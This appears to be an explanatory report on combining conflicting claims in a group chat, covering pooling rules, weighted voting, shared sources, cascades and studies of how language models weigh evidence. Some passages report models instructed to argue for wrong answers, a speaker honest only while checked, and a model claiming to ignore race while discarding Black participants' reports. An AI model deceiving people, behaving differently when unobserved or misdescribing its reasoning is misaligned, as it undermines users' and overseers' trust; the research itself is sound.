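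A different advantage of the geometric pool is that its result doesn't depend on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose that after Dan says 0.8 and Ana says 0.3, someone posts a photo that everyone agrees is three times as likely if the museum is open. The assistant can pool the estimates and then update on the photo, or update each estimate and then pool. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 either way. Linear pooling gives 0.79 the first way and 0.74 the second, so the answer depends on when the photo arrived. Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference. According to *LLM-Prior* (2025), Genest and colleagues proved that the geometric pool is the only such rule.

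Geometric pooling lets one person veto an answer. If Ana says there is no chance that the museum is open, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others think. Linear pooling gives nobody a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage, since a member may have good reason to rule out an undesirable outcome. In a group chat, the lack of a veto looks more like an advantage, because people write "no way" about things that turn out to be true. An assistant that uses geometric pooling should therefore treat such a remark as a low but nonzero probability.

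### Why forecasters push averages away from 0.5

If two people independently arrive at 0.8, their average is also 0.8, but together they have better evidence than either had alone, so the average is too cautious. Forecasters often correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability further from 0.5. One way is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor γ above 1. Here, γ = 1.5 gives 0.89, while γ = 2 gives 0.94, the answer for two fully independent speakers.

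*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites two reasons for extremizing that Baron and colleagues identified in 2014. The first is that people hold partly independent information, as in this example. The second is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Someone whose evidence justifies 0.95 can overstate the probability by at most 0.05 but can understate it by much more, so random errors tend to pull the average toward 0.5.

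How far the assistant should push the average away from 0.5 depends on how much the speakers' information overlaps and how overconfident they are. If they all read the same notice, γ should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. Tammet and colleagues show that if every speaker exaggerates their log-odds by a factor k, the assistant should divide each report's log-odds by k before adding them up. With two independent speakers who both double their log-odds, the corrections for independence and overconfidence cancel out, and the plain geometric pool is exact. If everyone in a chat is "100% sure", the average may need to be pulled back toward 0.5.

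Where there is enough past data, we can use it to decide how to weigh conflicting claims. Peng and colleagues combined forecasts of real events from 70 language-model forecasters, using coefficients learned from earlier questions. The coefficients could adjust both the balance between two forecasters and how extreme their combined forecast was. The researchers sorted the forecasters into 16 groups and looked in each for pairs that could beat the strongest member without including it. Learned linear pooling found such a pair in 11 groups. The groups had about 70 possible pairs on average, so this doesn't mean that any two forecasters can beat the strongest one. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

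### One person, one vote

If all the speakers are equally reliable, their claims deserve equal weight, and the best rule is a simple majority combined with the prior. This rule is also sensible when reliabilities differ but the assistant can't tell who is more reliable. In the group of two people with reliability 0.9 and three with reliability 0.6, picking someone at random gives the right answer 72% of the time, and a majority vote gives it 87.7% of the time. Knowing who the two experts are would add only five percentage points.

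Counting votes equally can be the best rule even when some speakers are known to be more reliable than others, as with the trio at 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70. With three speakers and an even prior, this is true whenever no speaker's weight exceeds the other two weights combined. The assistant therefore only needs to estimate reliability well enough to notice when one speaker is much more reliable than the others.

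The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several arguments for including people whose competence is in doubt. One is that excluding them from a democratic decision is unfair even if they are less competent. That argument barely applies to the museum's opening hours, which nobody has a right to help determine. Another is that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, might be misleading. This applies to the chat, so if the assistant knows only Dan's spelling and how recently he joined, it is probably better to give his claim equal weight.

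### Optimal weights for language models' answers

Researchers can measure the benefit of weighting more easily with language models than with friends, because models will answer thousands of questions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that when models answer independently and their accuracies are known, no rule using the same information is right more often than log-odds weighting. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for yes-or-no questions.

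Ai and colleagues also extend the rule to questions with K possible answers. A speaker with reliability p gets a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the largest total wins. A reliability of 0.6 gets a weight of 1.50 with four options, compared with 0.41 with two. If wrong answers scatter evenly over the other three options, two people are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Even someone who is right only 40% of the time gets some weight, because guessing would be right 25% of the time.

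In a simulation with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, four speakers had reliabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, the best speaker alone 90.3%, and optimally weighted voting 91.4%. Most of the gain over majority voting came from preventing the weaker speakers from outvoting the best one.

On real data, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy without an answer key, using how often the models gave the same answer. They combined four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

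| Task | Majority vote | Estimated optimal weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers is preferred (UltraFeedback) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Predicting whether a mother will listen to a health message (ARMMAN) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

Weighted voting beat majority voting by only half a point to a point and a half, partly because the models often agreed, in which case every rule gives the same answer. On the exam questions where they differed, the gain was 3.4 points. On a harder set, where at least two models had picked the same wrong option, majority voting got 17.2% right and weighted voting got 24.8%. The best single model still beat the weighted vote on the exam as a whole, though nobody could have identified that model without the answer key.

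Weighting made a much larger difference in groups with one strong member. When Ai and colleagues combined Phi-4 with three weaker models on the health messages, majority voting was right 70.1% of the time and the weighted vote 84.3%. All four groups that included both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 scored exactly 84.3%, so Phi-4's answer probably determined the weighted vote by itself. But when the researchers estimated the models' accuracy with a second method, the same formula scored only 68.5% for this group, worse than majority voting.

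## Counting independent sources rather than voices

The log-odds sum gave the museum a 73% chance of being open, assuming Ana, Ben and Carla each found out separately that it was closed. If instead all three read the same old web page, and such pages are right 60% of the time, the assistant has only one piece of evidence for "closed" and should count it once. Dan's claim still multiplies the odds for "open" by 9, but the web page divides them by 1.5 once instead of three times. The odds rise from 2.67 to 6, and the probability rises from 73% to about 86%. If the friends should go only when the probability is above 75%, the assistant should now advise them to go.

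Agreement is strong evidence when everyone could be wrong only by coincidence. If three independent speakers are each right with probability 0.6, they all say "closed" with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 when the museum is closed and 0.4³ = 0.064 when it is open. Their agreement is therefore 3.375 times as likely if the museum is closed. If all three are repeating the same page, a single error on that page makes them all wrong. The probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, and their ratio is 1.5, the same as for a single speaker.

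People can also make the same error without having read the same page, for instance when the three who say "closed" all rely on the rule that most museums close on Mondays. The assistant's prior of 0.7 for "closed" already includes that rule, so the assistant should combine only the prior and Dan's claim. This gives odds of 3/7 × 9 = 3.86 for "open", or a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.53 when the other three were counted as independent.

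Often the assistant suspects a shared source but can't confirm it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the three people read the same page and a 50% chance that they checked separately. Averaging the two cases, the probability that all three say "closed" is 0.408 if the museum is closed and 0.232 if it is open, a ratio of 1.76. The probability that the museum is open is then 0.84, much closer to the result for one shared page than to the result for three separate checks. This is because people who read the same page always agree in this example, while three independent speakers would agree only 28% of the time, so their agreement makes a shared source more likely.

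### How much partly shared evidence is worth

Most real cases lie between full copying and full independence. Imagine that seven friends estimate how long the queue will be. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The average of n such estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

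m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of independent estimates. With n = 7 and r = 0.5, it is 7/4 = 1.75, so seven friends are worth less than two independent ones. Adding more friends hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to Clemen and Winkler (1985).

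The formula is exact for averages of this kind, but only a guide for yes-or-no claims. Shao and colleagues worked out exact weights for a simple model of such claims, in which a source is right or wrong and each person who reports it may flip its answer by mistake. They held the reliability of each report at 0.65 and varied the correlation between two reports' correctness.

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
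|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of three reports, by the formula | 3 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Exact weight of three agreeing reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |

The exact weights are in units of one independent report. At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. The formula is close to these weights, but it ignores whether the reports agree. If two people say the source supports "closed" and one says "open", the exact weight is always one report for "closed", however strong the correlation, as long as it is below 1.

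### Cascades

Friends in a chat usually read each other's messages before they write. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that, as a result, later speakers can add no information even if everyone reasons well. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private clue that points to the right option with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them.

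Let p be 0.6. Ana goes first and follows her clue. Ben follows his if it agrees with Ana's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two clues cancel out. If both say "closed", Carla should say "closed" whatever her own clue is. A clue for "open" would only cancel out Ana's, and Ben's message would still favor "closed". Everyone after Carla is in the same position, so their messages reveal nothing about their clues, which is called an information cascade.

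The first two people are both right 48% of the time and both wrong 28% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. If the line is long enough, a cascade is almost certain to form, and it leads to the right answer 63% of the time. One person alone is right 60% of the time, and a majority of eleven independent people is right 75% of the time.

People in a chat can give reasons as well as verdicts, which makes a strict cascade less likely. But an assistant should still give little weight to a late "yeah, closed" that adds no detail. It should give more weight to Dan's disagreement if he has read the other messages. In the model, nobody with an ordinary clue would break a cascade, so a late speaker who disagrees may have better information than the rest, though some people just like to disagree.

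### How people handle repeated evidence

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people correct for evidence that reaches them more than once. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. Participants saw the first computer's number directly and heard about the others through three intermediaries. In the uncorrelated version, each intermediary passed on one computer's number. In the correlated version, each intermediary reported the average of that computer's number and the first computer's.

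Participants could undo the averaging because they had seen the first number. If they just averaged the numbers they received, the first computer's estimate had a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (full correction) to 1 (taking every number at face value). The median score was 0.68 in the correlated version and 0.05 in the uncorrelated one, with 47 people in each.

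Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, with a median of 0.65. But the median was 0 in a simpler version of the correlated task. This means many people can make the correction when they notice it is needed, so an assistant that lists who relied on which source could help the friends as well as itself.

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which people judged an opinion to be more common in a group when one member had expressed it repeatedly, even when they knew that all the repetitions came from that member. The participants were judging how popular the opinion was, not whether it was true, but anyone who treats popularity as evidence of truth would then give the repeated opinion too much weight.

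### Whether language models discount copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four language models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had almost nothing to go on except the news reports in the prompt. Each claim came with either one report or several identical reports from different invented outlets, and the models had to answer true or false. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

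| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on the two smaller models. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash already accepted nearly every report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since nothing in the reports distinguished true claims from false ones.

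The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 62%. In a group chat, a copied claim normally arrives under several people's names, which is more like copies from several outlets.

The note had no significant effect on the two smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. If three reprints count as one report, the model should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with one report. It accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. If an assistant learns that Ana, Ben and Carla all used the same page, it could make the same mistake and ignore the page.

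These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to guess where the reports came from when the prompt had no note. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, with prompts that described the origin of each report. It compared cases where two speakers relayed the same observation with cases where they relayed separate ones. Switching from shared to separate observations moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

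The small open model Qwen3.5-27B also distinguished voices from sources. Adding a second speaker who relayed the same observation changed its choices by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by another 58.7 points. But this sensitivity varies between models. When Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, the effect of independence was 70 points for GPT-5.4 and only 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol.

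### Telling a model to count each source once

Zhang and colleagues measured whether models react to shared sources, but their scenarios had no exact right answer for how much the models should react. Shao and colleagues wrote 2,976 small problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact, two sources and three reports from each source. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly their errors were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability and compare it with the model's answer.

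Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. When a source's three reports were effectively copies, it gave them nearly as much weight as three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and stayed at the prior.

The researchers then added an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once. This instruction is correct when the later reports are pure copies, and in that case Haiku's typical error (root mean square) fell from 18 percentage points to 3. But when reports from one source had independent errors, the instruction made the models discard good evidence. Haiku's typical error rose from 12 points to 21, and the errors of Opus and Sol rose from almost nothing to 21.

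Two people can name the same source and still provide separate evidence. If Ana and Ben both phoned the museum but spoke to different employees, who each checked the rota, their two reports are stronger evidence than one. A rule to count each source once would miss this. A note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting, without giving numbers, did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with copies.

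If an assistant has to reduce each source to one vote, it should use the majority of that source's reports, because the earliest may be a slip. In the researchers' calculations, when the reports were independent, this rule had less than half the squared error of using the earliest report.

The two strongest models achieved their near-perfect scores with information that a chat doesn't provide. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, the prompt described the dependence between sources only in words, and Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Neither could be expected to match it every time without all the numbers, but the drop suggests that strong models find it harder to find out how far the speakers' evidence overlaps than to do the arithmetic.

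### Grouping claims by origin

Another remedy is to sort out the copies before the model sees them. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

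Some of this was due to layout, since four records have extra headers and labels. When Liu and colleagues made the layout and length identical, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points, though all 16 had the expected sign. In another test with invented product reviews, the sign reversed for some models. Grouping lets developers control what a model receives, but they still have to measure how their own model responds to it.

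Liu and colleagues recommend removing exact copies within each group but keeping any details that add information. If Ana has cited the web page and Ben mentions that it is dated 2023, the assistant should keep the date. The page still counts as one source, but its age is a reason to trust it less.

Metales and colleagues tested grouping in a simulated stream of news. False claims arrived as one report and ten copies, and a program grouped the copies so that the model received only one report from each group. This lowered the four models' acceptance rate for copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by at most 4.2 points.

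The program found copies by comparing wording. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that language models had reworded. A second method, which checked whether a report added new names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of these rewrites. It recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had written up the same source in their own way.

Friends in a chat are more like the journalists, because they seldom paste each other's sentences. Their messages may also be too short to reveal where the information came from. Ana and Ben could both write "it's closed" after phoning the museum separately or after reading the same page. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if two situations with different origins can produce the same text, no method that sees only the text can always tell them apart.

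### When too little disagreement is a clue

The pattern of answers can sometimes help to show whether sources are independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 such advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but there is still a 61% chance that at least two of them will be in the minority, so disagreement is normal even in a good panel.

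A panel that disagrees less than this may share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a dissent deficit, and warn that easy questions and unequal abilities can also produce one. Unanimity is hard to interpret for the same reason. If n advisers with reliability p are independent, they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If their errors are correlated, they can all be wrong much more often, and the votes alone don't show whether everyone is right or wrong.

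The work is theoretical and includes no data from real models, but the concern applies to friends who each ask a chatbot. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. If Ana and Ben each got the answer "closed" from a different chatbot, the assistant shouldn't treat the two answers as independent checks. The assistant may also tend to make the same error, so its prior may not be independent of those answers.

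Counting disagreements reveals little in a small group. Seven independent people who are each right 60% of the time would all agree only 3% of the time, so unanimity among them would be suspicious unless the question was easy. Three such people would all agree 28% of the time, which is too often for their unanimity to mean much.

### What to ask the speakers

The simplest way for the assistant to find a shared source is to ask everyone, including Dan, "How do you know?" Asking only the majority would hold them to a stricter standard, and Dan may have copied his claim too.

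If someone cites a page, the assistant can ask which page and when they looked. It also helps to ask where a site got its information, because two friends may name different websites that both copied the museum's old timetable. If someone heard the claim from another person, the assistant should ask whether that person is in the chat. Someone who used a chatbot can check whether it gave a link.

To detect a cascade, the assistant can ask, "What did you think before you read Ana's message?" People may not remember accurately, but "no idea" is a useful answer because it means the speaker was only repeating the group's view. The assistant can then ask whether anyone has evidence from outside the shared page. A photo of the door or a phone call would add more than another person who had read the page.

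These questions take up people's time, so the assistant should ask them only when the answers could change its advice. Here they could, because learning that the majority relied on the same page would raise the probability of "open" above the 75% that the friends need. The answers could also support the majority's claim. Suppose Ana and Carla read the page, but Ben replies that he phoned the museum this morning, which makes him as reliable as Dan. Ben's and Dan's claims then cancel out, the page counts once, and the probability that the museum is closed is 60%.

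## Estimating who is reliable

The museum calculation assumed that Dan is right 90% of the time and his friends 60%, and the result depended heavily on those numbers. In a real chat, the assistant has to estimate them from what it knows about each speaker. It should estimate how reliable each speaker is on the kind of question being asked, because someone who is always right about trains may know nothing about museums.

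### Evidence about a speaker

The best evidence of a speaker's reliability is a record of their checked answers to similar questions. If they got k of n right, a simple estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. If Dan has been right about opening hours four times out of five, the estimate is 5/7, or 0.71. One right answer out of one gives 0.67. The rule never produces 0 or 1, so nobody gets an infinite weight. For a speaker with no record, it gives 0.5, which is too low for most everyday claims, since people who say a museum is closed usually have some reason to think so.

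A person's track record can mislead if the earlier questions were easier, or if the group only checked claims that already looked doubtful. An assistant can also rely too much on a record from one subject when judging claims about another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of river forecasts by two invented villagers, one of whom had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated explanations of other events, such as that conditions in the goat pens were causing a fever. Five of the six rated these explanations 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them. This isn't strictly an error, because the scenario had no right answer, but skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised its rating by 15.5 points for new river forecasts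 but only 3.3 for these explanations.

Direct access to the fact is the next best evidence that someone is reliable. Dan is worth listening to if he walked through the museum last Monday, and so is Jonas if he phoned the print shop. Both could still be wrong, because last Monday may not have been a holiday and whoever answered the phone may have been guessing.

Reasons help if someone can check them. "There's a notice on the door, here's a photo" is good evidence, while "they always close after a long weekend" is only plausible, and plausible reasons are easy to produce for either side. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write a short argument for both answers to each of 500 yes-or-no questions. When a supposed expert disagreed with a model and added one of these arguments, five models changed their answers 13 to 36 percentage points more often than when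 the expert gave no argument. The prompts also differed in the amount of filler text, so the arguments may not explain the whole increase.

Credentials matter if they give someone access to the fact in dispute. If people disagree about a museum's holiday hours, someone who works at the ticket desk is in a position to know them. A doctorate in chemistry doesn't help, and even the museum's curator may not know. In a chat, people can also claim credentials they don't have.

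Stated confidence is the weakest evidence, because people use words like "definitely" very differently. It becomes useful when the assistant knows how often a person has been right when confident. If Dan has been right only half the times he said he was certain, his certainty adds nothing.

These cues overlap, so the assistant shouldn't add them up as if they were separate. If Dan has a good record because he works at the museum, his record already reflects his job.

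### Estimating reliability from agreement

Groups rarely keep a record of who was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate both people's reliability and the right answers from only the answers people gave. The method relies on the tendency of reliable people to agree with each other.

Suppose the four friends have answered five earlier yes-or-no questions and nobody checked the answers.

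| Question | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Chance that Ana and Dan are right, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The probability of each answer starts as the share of people who gave it. A person's reliability is then the average probability of their answers, which is 0.75 for Ana and Dan, 0.65 for Ben and 0.55 for Carla.

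The next step uses these reliabilities to recalculate the probability of each answer, multiplying the odds as before. On question 5, the group split two against two. Ana's and Dan's answers each multiply the odds for "no" by 3, while Ben's and Carla's divide them by 1.86 and 1.22. The odds are 9/2.27, or about 4 to 1, so "no" now has a probability of 0.80. Averaging the new probabilities gives a reliability of 0.89 for Ana and Dan, 0.63 for Ben and 0.43 for Carla. The method repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

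After a second round, Ana and Dan each score 0.99, which is far too high for five unchecked questions. They score this high because they always agree. The method would give them the same scores if Dan were copying Ana, so it needs independent speakers and many more questions.

It also can't tell a group that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. If we reverse every answer in the last two columns and replace each reliability p with 1 − p, the result fits the friends' answers equally well. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three language models discuss whether claims were true, and secretly instructed two of them to argue for the wrong answer. Without an answer key, the Dawid–Skene method was right 17.5% of the time, and reversing its answers would have made it right 82.5% of the time. Even when no model was instructed to argue for the wrong answer,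 the method scored 65.9%, compared with 73.4% for a majority vote.

With four people and a single question, the method only increases confidence in the majority's view. If Ana, Ben and Carla say "closed" and Dan says "open", their starting reliabilities are 0.75 and his is 0.25. After one round, the probability of "closed" is 99%, although the only information is still the three-to-one split.

### The surprisingly popular answer

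*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 neighbours privately say whether the museum will open on a holiday Monday, and 35 of them say "open". When a museum does open on such a day, 35% of people typically hear of it, and when it doesn't, 10% wrongly believe that it will. Everyone knows these rates and starts from a 30% chance that the museum will open. By Bayes' theorem, someone who has heard that it will open puts the chance at 60%, and so expects 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25% of people to say "open". The others put the chance at 24% and expect 16%. The average prediction is about 19%. Since 35% actually said "open", that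 answer is surprisingly popular, and the rule picks it even though the other 65 neighbours said "closed".

This works because every prediction is a mixture of 35% and 10%, so it must be below the true share of 35% if the museum is open and above the true share of 10% if it is closed. In the second case, "closed" is the surprisingly popular answer.

The rule needs a large crowd, because in a small one the actual shares vary too much by chance. If one of our four friends says "open", the actual share is 25%, which is above the average prediction of 18%, so the rule picks "open". But with the same rates, Bayes' theorem gives "open" a probability of only 36%. When the museum is closed, at least one of four people would still say "open" 34% of the time, and the rule would be wrong in all of those cases.

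It also fails if nobody has better information than the rest, or if people are bad at guessing what others think. In a group chat, most people have already read the other answers, so their predictions of those answers are of little use. With four people and one question, neither method replaces asking how each person knows.

### How models respond to expert labels

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how much the label given to a group affects whether a model adopts the group's answer. They gave four models yes-or-no questions and a group's unanimous answer, and described the group as friends, domain experts or other language models. Under every label, the group's answer was right about half the time. When a group of nine was wrong about a reading passage, the models gave the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the group consisted of experts and 16% if it consisted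 of language models. On moral questions, the figures were 64% and 39%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

Some of these answers would have been wrong even without a group, so the difference in percentages between the labels is more informative than the percentages themselves. Following the experts was reasonable, because the prompt didn't mention that they were right only half the time, and nine real experts who agree are usually worth listening to.

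In another test, a human and a language model gave opposite answers. The models seldom changed their answer, but when they did, they moved toward a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, and toward a friend only 28% to 40%.

A label such as "specialist" should count for less when the model already has the evidence. Tang and Lin asked five models 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then told the model that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10% of its right answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt called it a specialist. The label made four of the five models change their answers more often, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4.

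A model that is usually right benefits from changing its answers only if it is much more likely to change wrong ones than right ones. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right, h the rate at which it changes right answers, and b the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by (1 − a)b − ah, which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). If 90% of its first answers are right, it must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. All five models were more likely to change wrong answers, but not by enough to benefit, and they lost 1.9 to 16.1 points of accuracy when the specialist disagreed.

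Tang and Lin also attributed an identical argument to the anonymous assistant and to the specialist, to isolate the effect of the label. The specialist label still raised the share of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for three models. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2 points.

The models also responded to details about the specialist's reliability, but not in proportion to how informative those details were. Adding "but they may be wrong" cut the share of answers Claude Sonnet 4 changed from 7.8% to 1.4%, while adding a good track record raised it only to 8.8%. The track record should have mattered more than the caveat, which adds almost no information because any expert may be wrong.

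### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, company or place, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

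This ranking is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known, but repetition easily overturned it. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, even though both copies came from the same user. When two users shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's. The copying problem from the previous section can therefore override a model's ranking of sources by reliability.

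Models can rank broad categories of sources sensibly and still fail to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news site had given a different number. How far the models moved toward the new number barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models did no better on reliability, though the newest model tested was GPT-5.

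Part of the problem is that the models made little use of their own judgments of the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with expert scores. The correlation between the size of the models' revisions and the sites' actual reliability rose, but only to 0.09. Asking an assistant to assess the speakers before it answers is therefore worthwhile but far from enough.

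### Systems that learn who is reliable

If someone eventually checks the answers, software can keep each source's record and calculate the weights. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) does this for a model that consults six others. For each question, it estimates how likely each of the six is to be right, based on that model's past results on similar questions and the content of its new answer. It then reduces the main model's attention to text from the less reliable ones.

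The memory also decides whether to use the advice at all. Let κ be the model's chance of being right alone, ρ its chance when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. If T is the estimated reliability of the best adviser, the model should consult when

Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ) ≥ κ.

With κ = 0.7, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, advice is worth using only if T is at least 0.5. If the model is stronger, with a higher κ, its advisers must be better for their advice to be worth using.

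Feng and colleagues tested the system while replacing more and more of the advice with convincing wrong answers. On the harder tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone. With ordinary advice, it scored 69.8% without the memory and 76.1% with it. When they tried to make all the advice misleading, its score fell to 50.6% without the memory but only to 68.6% with it, because the model then consulted its advisers on 21% of questions instead of 90%.

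The memory was already useful after about 170 checked questions, which is few for a company but more than most groups of friends will ever check. The memory also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't add it to a model they can only use through another company's interface.

Stan and Napoletano's method, Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, needs only about 25 checked answers. It uses only the record of who proposed, challenged or conceded each answer in a discussion, not the arguments or how confident anyone claims to be. A proposal or concession counts as a vote for an answer, and a challenge counts as a vote against it. The method weights each vote by the speaker's estimated reliability. In the simplest case, this is the familiar log-odds sum.

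Giving negative weights to speakers who are usually wrong helps against liars. When two of the three models argued for the wrong answer, a majority vote was right 36.9% of the time and the weighted method 73.4%. A version that learned each speaker's error rate separately for true and false claims was right 89.2% of the time. Without any liars, the basic weighted method was right 75.1% of the time, less than two percentage points better than a majority vote.

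During discussion, the liars talked the honest model out of right answers. When Stan and Napoletano used only the votes from before the discussion, the basic method's accuracy rose from about 73% to 93%. This is another reason to ask people what they thought before they read the others' messages.

Both systems assume that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. A speaker who is honest while someone is checking and lies afterwards keeps a high weight until the system learns from new checked answers.

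### When people are believed less because of who they are

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described how prejudice can cause a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants, which Fricker calls a credibility deficit. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes the book's definition of the resulting injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower." Giving Ana less weight because of her accent would be a credibility deficit, but giving more weight to a friend who works at the museum would not.

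*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested for such deficits with a game in which the right weight is known. A participant draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour, and the model estimates how likely the report is to be true. The model doesn't know that 80% of the reports are true. The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

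GPT-5.6 Luna, at its high reasoning setting, often answered exactly 0.5, which gives the participant's report no weight. It did this for 46% of participants whom the prompt described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Its other estimates were slightly higher for Black participants, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.81 for white participants. Across all answers, the averages were 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. An audit that excluded the 0.5 answers would have found a small bias in favour of Black participants.

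The model often justified answering 0.5 by stating that it would not take race into account. But ignoring a person's race means giving their report the same weight as anyone else's, and the model had instead discarded the report. Among the other models, Claude Opus 5 never answered 0.5 and trusted Black participants a little more, while GPT-5.6 Terra discarded reports from white participants more often.

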